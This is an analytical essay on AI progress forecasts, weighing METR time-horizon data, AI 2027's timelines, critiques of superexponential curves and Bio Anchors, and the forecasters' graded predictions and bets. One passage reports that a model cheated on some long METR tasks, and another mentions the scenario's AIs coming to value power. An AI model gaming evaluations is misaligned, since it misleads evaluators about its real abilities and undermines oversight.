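*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November METR update to which Jurkovic also contributed, has the newest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

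This strongly supports the forecasters on speed, but it gives less support to the superexponential curve. METR's estimate of the doubling time for 2024 and early 2025 was already about three and a half months, so the doublings have not visibly shortened. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the forecasters' 4.5 months would have fallen to 2.5 by November 2026, even without any help from AI research. An average could hide a very recent change, and Lifland's zone of weeks to months has only just begun. But for now the record looks like fast exponential growth, and the dates from the two fastest curves in titotal's table have already proved too early.

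METR's measured pace of progress seems more reliable than its individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers would need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, the doubling time could be wrong too, but the check did not test this.

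Long horizons are the hardest to measure. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of those 228 tasks took people that long. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of them in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. The November update added longer tasks to address the shortage.

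The speed-up that first made a superexponential curve look attractive is also in some doubt. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Crossing this easy range may explain some of the earlier acceleration, but not all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, so there is no sign so far that extending the horizon gets easier as tasks get longer.

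Whether the forecast still needs the superexponential curve depends on whose threshold one accepts. From a horizon of one 40-hour working week in November 2026, steady doublings every 3.6 months reach Jurkovic's threshold of six weeks in about nine months, around August 2027, and Lifland's threshold of ten years in mid-2029. If the 40-hour figure is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the 80% horizons in the forecast would arrive somewhat later. If six weeks on METR's tasks is enough, a superhuman coder in 2027 or soon after no longer requires accelerating growth.

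The November results support Lifland's caution in setting the bar so high. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Will growth flatten instead?

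Other sceptics make the opposite complaint, that no exponential lasts forever and most turn into sigmoids, S-shaped curves that level off. Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He grants that AI progress will flatten eventually, but argues that people are bad at guessing when. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level out, and energy forecasters have done the same with the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's horizons, and the next model released was well above it.

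titotal had said much the same about the RE-Bench fit: until growth has clearly begun to slow, the data cannot show where a sigmoid will top out. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting one to time horizons.

Alexander suggests Lindy's Law as a default for anyone who doesn't trust detailed models of AI progress. The law says that, with no other information, a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. Under the simplest version of the rule, the chance that a trend of age *a* survives another *s* years is *a*/(*a* + *s*). The chance that this trend ends within two years is therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22%, which is the figure he gives.

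The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the shape of the distribution, and Alexander himself asks what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. In his version, seven years is the median remaining life, and the average is infinite. If seven years is the average instead, as his first statement of the law suggests, the standard alternative gives 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

The starting date matters more, because AI 2027 needed something close to the fast pace that began around 2024. That pace was about two years old when Alexander wrote, so by Lindy's Law it had an even chance of ending within another two. Lindy's Law is also a reason to expect a trend to keep its shape. If doublings have been steady, it counts against a switch to ever-shorter doublings as much as against a flattening. Alexander's reply therefore works against people who are sure that AI will stall, but it doesn't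 support the superexponential curve.

Alexander uses the same rule in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* to argue against the view that the danger is remote because language models can never become AGI. If AGI needs a breakthrough as large as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, the rule gives a median wait of nine more years, since nine have passed since 2017. It also gives a 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years. For a breakthrough as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years.

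This is enough to show that AGI could be near even if it needs a new paradigm. But the figures are for any breakthrough of that size, not necessarily the one AGI requires. Alexander also expects companies to scale up a new method quickly, since they will already have the computing power. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer.

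## Is a detailed scenario a sound way to forecast?

Other critics object more to the form of AI 2027 than to its numbers. Anyone writing a month-by-month story has to pick one outcome at hundreds of points where a probability distribution can include several.

### The likeliest story and the likeliest date

Every added detail makes a story less probable as a whole, so a scenario as specific as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Eli Lifland agrees in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In one important turn of the plot, the AIs come to value power and other things that help with almost any goal for their own sake. Lifland recalls the team giving this a chance of maybe 10 or 20%, and says any other specific guess about an AI's goals would be unlikely too.

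Improbable details only weaken the forecast if its conclusion depends on them. For instance, the AI Futures Project suspects that AI will be good at manipulating people, but says its big-picture forecast doesn't change if that is wrong. The forecast does depend on the superhuman coder, because the takeoff can't start without one.

The date is harder to defend, since the title puts a year on the whole sequence. Max Harms observed in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that almost nobody connected with the project expected events to move as fast as they do in the story. Alexander gave events moving that fast about a 20% chance.

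In its defence, the team says it wrote the story by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. It wrote one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, and when it reached the end it scrapped the draft and started over. A story written this way leaves out any delay that is unlikely on its own. The forecasters' median date is later than the story's because it reflects all the possible delays together.

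An alternative scenario by a writer called Yitzi shows how this works. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied by supposing that each shock has a 30% chance of happening. If the three are independent, the possibilities are:

- no shock at all: 0.7³ = 34%
- at least one shock: 1 − 0.7³ = 66%
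- one particular shock and neither of the others: 0.3 × 0.7² = 15%
- all three, as in Yitzi's version: 0.3³ = 3%

A scenario without shocks will be wrong about 66% of the time, but it is still more than twice as likely as any particular combination of shocks. That makes it the best choice if you have to pick one scenario, though its date is a poor basis for planning. The 66% would be lower if shocks tend to occur together, as they might if a war over Taiwan crashed the markets.

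Some shocks also matter less than they seem to. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that American tariffs could make an advanced AI data centre 15 to 17% more expensive. The computing power behind the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year, a rate that would make up 17% in six or seven weeks. A recession that slowed this growth would do more damage, because the shortfall would widen every year.

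The modal defence has a subtler weakness, because always choosing the most likely next step can produce a date well before the mode, let alone the median. If a story has ten steps, and each takes one month with 60% probability and four months with 40%, the most likely next step is always a quick one, so the story ends after ten months. But the chance that all ten steps are quick is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, and the most likely total is 22 months.

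The AI Futures Project's actual claim is safer than this, because it doesn't rely on the story. A note on the scenario's website says that 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". But they added the note "to prevent misunderstandings" on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, when a great many people had already seen the title.

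### A story with appendices

titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed course when it kept spreading and a YouTube video about it drew millions of views. titotal's complaint was that, unlike other short stories about AI, this one came with five research appendices and simulation code, and so looked like rigorous forecasting.

The worry about detailed scenarios is reasonable, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare outline, although the outline is always at least as probable. AI 2027's website credits Alexander with "the fun parts of the story" and his co-authors with the boring parts. Most readers probably remember the fun parts rather than the boring parts, which contain the wide error bars.

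The economist Tyler Cowen, who had long argued that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", took titotal's findings as vindication. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this absurd in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025). He argued that titotal's critique was itself peer review, because a qualified stranger had gone through the code, shown the forecasters a draft and published the results, and the forecasters were improving their model in response.

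Before AI 2027 was published, over 100 people, including dozens of experts, gave feedback on it, and the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played companies and governments. None of this caught the coding bug in the timelines model. Journal referees might well have missed it too, since many never run an author's code, and a slow journal could have delayed publication until after the dates of the first predictions.

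Still, Mowshowitz's defence has a drawback, which he partly admits when he says that authors must earn peer review with views. If experts scrutinise a work only after it becomes popular, its errors reach the public first. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, but the forecasters disclosed the bug in December. Few of those visitors are likely to have come back to read the correction.

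Mowshowitz also thought that titotal's own headline, which called the model "bad", was meant to lower AI 2027's status. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the word for roughly that reason, arguing that many people read only titles and that titotal wanted them to know a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. That many people read only titles is also a reason not to name a forecast after a year, as AI 2027 does.

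### Acting on a fallible model

titotal also objected to people making life decisions on the strength of the model. Mowshowitz replied that this held a forecast of the future to the standards of physics, and that people have to make the decisions anyway. Someone choosing a career or setting a policy relies on some guess about when powerful AI will arrive, even if they never write it down.

Alexander makes a similar argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, using a forecast that failed in the opposite direction. Cotra's 2020 model estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI and when someone would be able to afford it. The date depended on "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

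Most of the error came from one parameter. Cotra had algorithms becoming 30% more efficient each year, while the true figure was about 200%, or a threefold gain. A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, and at a constant growth rate, crossing it takes:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
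|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting one number removes eight and a half years, and correcting all the others removes less than two more. The same happens with the full model, Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI's contribution to its own development. Its median was 2043, and with the real growth figures it becomes 2030.

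Cotra's 30% came mainly from a single study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a program called AlexNet halved about every 16 months, which is a gain of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the figure, reasoning that researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on the whole problem of building AGI. Later work found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold from task to task. Researchers have already found most of the improvements on easy tasks like AlexNet's, but many remain at the frontier, so Cotra should have raised the figure.

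Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model, and the blogger nostalgebraist had singled it out as weak. Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, warned that entering such numbers as fixed values made the model overconfident. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. AI 2027's timelines model had the same flaw because it assumed that each doubling took a fixed 10% less time than the last.

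A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, another parameter would have changed to keep the date respectable. AI 2027's forecasters acknowledge a similar risk in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, although Lifland did look at the results of a simplified version first.

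Alexander concludes that uncertainty is no reason to relax, because a flawed forecast can as easily be too slow as too fast. He treats models like Cotra's as "small updates", worth making because people otherwise know almost nothing about the date. This is fairly close to titotal's position, since someone who makes only small updates won't rearrange their life because of one simulation. They differ over what to do without a good model. titotal's standard leaves people with their prior guesses, and Bio Anchors suggests that in 2020 even the careful guesses were about twenty years too late. I think Alexander has the stronger argument, but his advice suits a probability distribution much better than a detailed scenario named after one year.

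### Bets and grades

The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against it and had confirmed two bets when it published its round-up of criticism. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder will exist by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*. Judged as of April 2028, Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right.

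At those odds, the group comes out ahead on average if AI 2027 has more than a one-in-nine chance of matching the earlier scenario. The round-up's writer nevertheless complains that "we're basically giving money away to Jan". If the complaint is serious, the writer thinks AI 2027 has less than about an 11% chance of being that accurate in its details.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario had placed in August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and Alexander shared the result in his October links post. These were the easiest predictions to get right, because they mostly extended trends in agents and benchmarks that were already visible in April. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether AI research will automate itself in 2027.

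In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the whole of 2025. For each measurable prediction they calculated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, then averaged by category. Depending on the type of average, progress was running at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually gives 75 to 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the graders thought gave that subject too much weight. Some of the results:

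| Prediction | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's margin over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench miss is bigger than it looks. The starting score was 72%, so AI made less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

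AI 2027 also scored poorly on its forecast of how much AI speeds up software research. After an independent 2026 review on the blog Second Thoughts pointed this out, one of AI 2027's authors replied that the low score came mostly from a revised estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start, rather than from slow growth since. That explanation is fair, but it also means the scenario began with a wrong estimate of its most important quantity.

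By August the forecasters had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90%. They thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the mid-2026 section was less accurate. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes getting chips a priority, but there was no sign of that. AI companies' security was also weaker than predicted. China was about four months behind the best American models, compared with about six in the story.

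The group's biggest error was about public attention. In spring 2025 a YouTube critic told the group it was underestimating how much AI hackers would alarm people. The group stood by its forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll. By August 2026 the survey it was tracking showed no rise, although the group thought AI had become much more prominent and that it should have chosen a better measure.

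Kokotajlo's earlier scenario had the same pattern of hits and misses. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that its technical claims held up but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is a bad sign for AI 2027's two endings, which depend on what a few executives and officials decide.

A pace of 75% still compares well with what others expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. The heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

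Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the grades to forecast. They compare the pace of real events with the scenario's, then lengthen or shorten the rest of its timeline to match. At 75% of the scenario's pace, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, Kokotajlo puts it in early 2028. A vague forecast couldn't be adjusted this way, which is an advantage of writing a detailed one. But the method assumes that the scenario gets the order and relative timing of later events right, and critics dispute its account of the takeoff. The result also depends on other assumptions. In February, expecting slower growth in computing power and staff pushed their adjusted takeoff back by up to a year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

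### The revised forecasts

The forecasters' dates moved later during 2025 and then came back. The milestones change from one update to the next, so the rows below are not strictly comparable:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo's median has moved from 2027 to 2028 |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation: 2029 for Kokotajlo, early 2030s for Lifland |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation: mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, with a similar shift for Lifland |
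| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 50% before 2029 for Kokotajlo, the most bullish |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027, for all the authors |

Some of the April change came from new data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. But Kokotajlo also used his judgement to lower the time horizon he thought full coding automation required, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

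The November change followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher. They could not determine why their August model had given such a low probability to what METR found. In February, AI's contribution to research had been among the scenario's least accurate predictions. By November, the forecasters judged the related pace of progress to be ahead of the scenario.

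In August, Lifland was glad he hadn't trusted the 2025 model. Its median forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030, which looked closer to the truth at the time. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the model's forecast will have been closer than his, though still too late.

Since August these forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. The newer medians therefore leave out some of the delays the group had used to explain why its median was later than its mode. A forecast of when these systems will actually appear would need to include those delays.

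Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other people who moved their dates after METR's report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also lists many who remain sceptical. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by an earlier sceptic, predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's findings make that prediction harder to defend, though it depends on what counts as meaningful.

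Alexander's own forecast is slower than his colleagues'. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause, he gives:

| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| AI surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | within 1 year of AGI | within 4 years | within 10 years |
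| AI does half of all knowledge-work jobs | within 3 years of AGI | within 10 years | not given |

The single scenario Alexander finds most likely has AGI arriving in 2031, three years before his median. He says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current timelines but sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. One reason is that Kokotajlo's view seems to need a multi-step argument for why scarce computing power won't slow algorithmic progress, which Alexander says he can't "entirely wrap my head around". Yet the software-only singularity he presented in April 2025 depends on the same claim.

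Scott Alexander's timelines were always longer than most of the team's, but he may now also think progress as fast as the scenario describes is less likely than he did before. Multiplying a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 by a 25% chance of going far beyond it within a year gives about 6%, compared with the 20% he gave in 2025. The combined probability should be higher than 6%, because if AGI arrives early, progress is probably also fast.

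Readers on Astral Codex Ten offered to bet against the 25%. One proposed three-to-one odds on whether employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of 2027. That bet wouldn't test his forecast, because AI might be able to do a job years before anyone uses it to do that job. By his numbers, the chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge work by 2030 is about 1 in 16, if the two steps are independent. A fair bet would need to test directly what AI can do.
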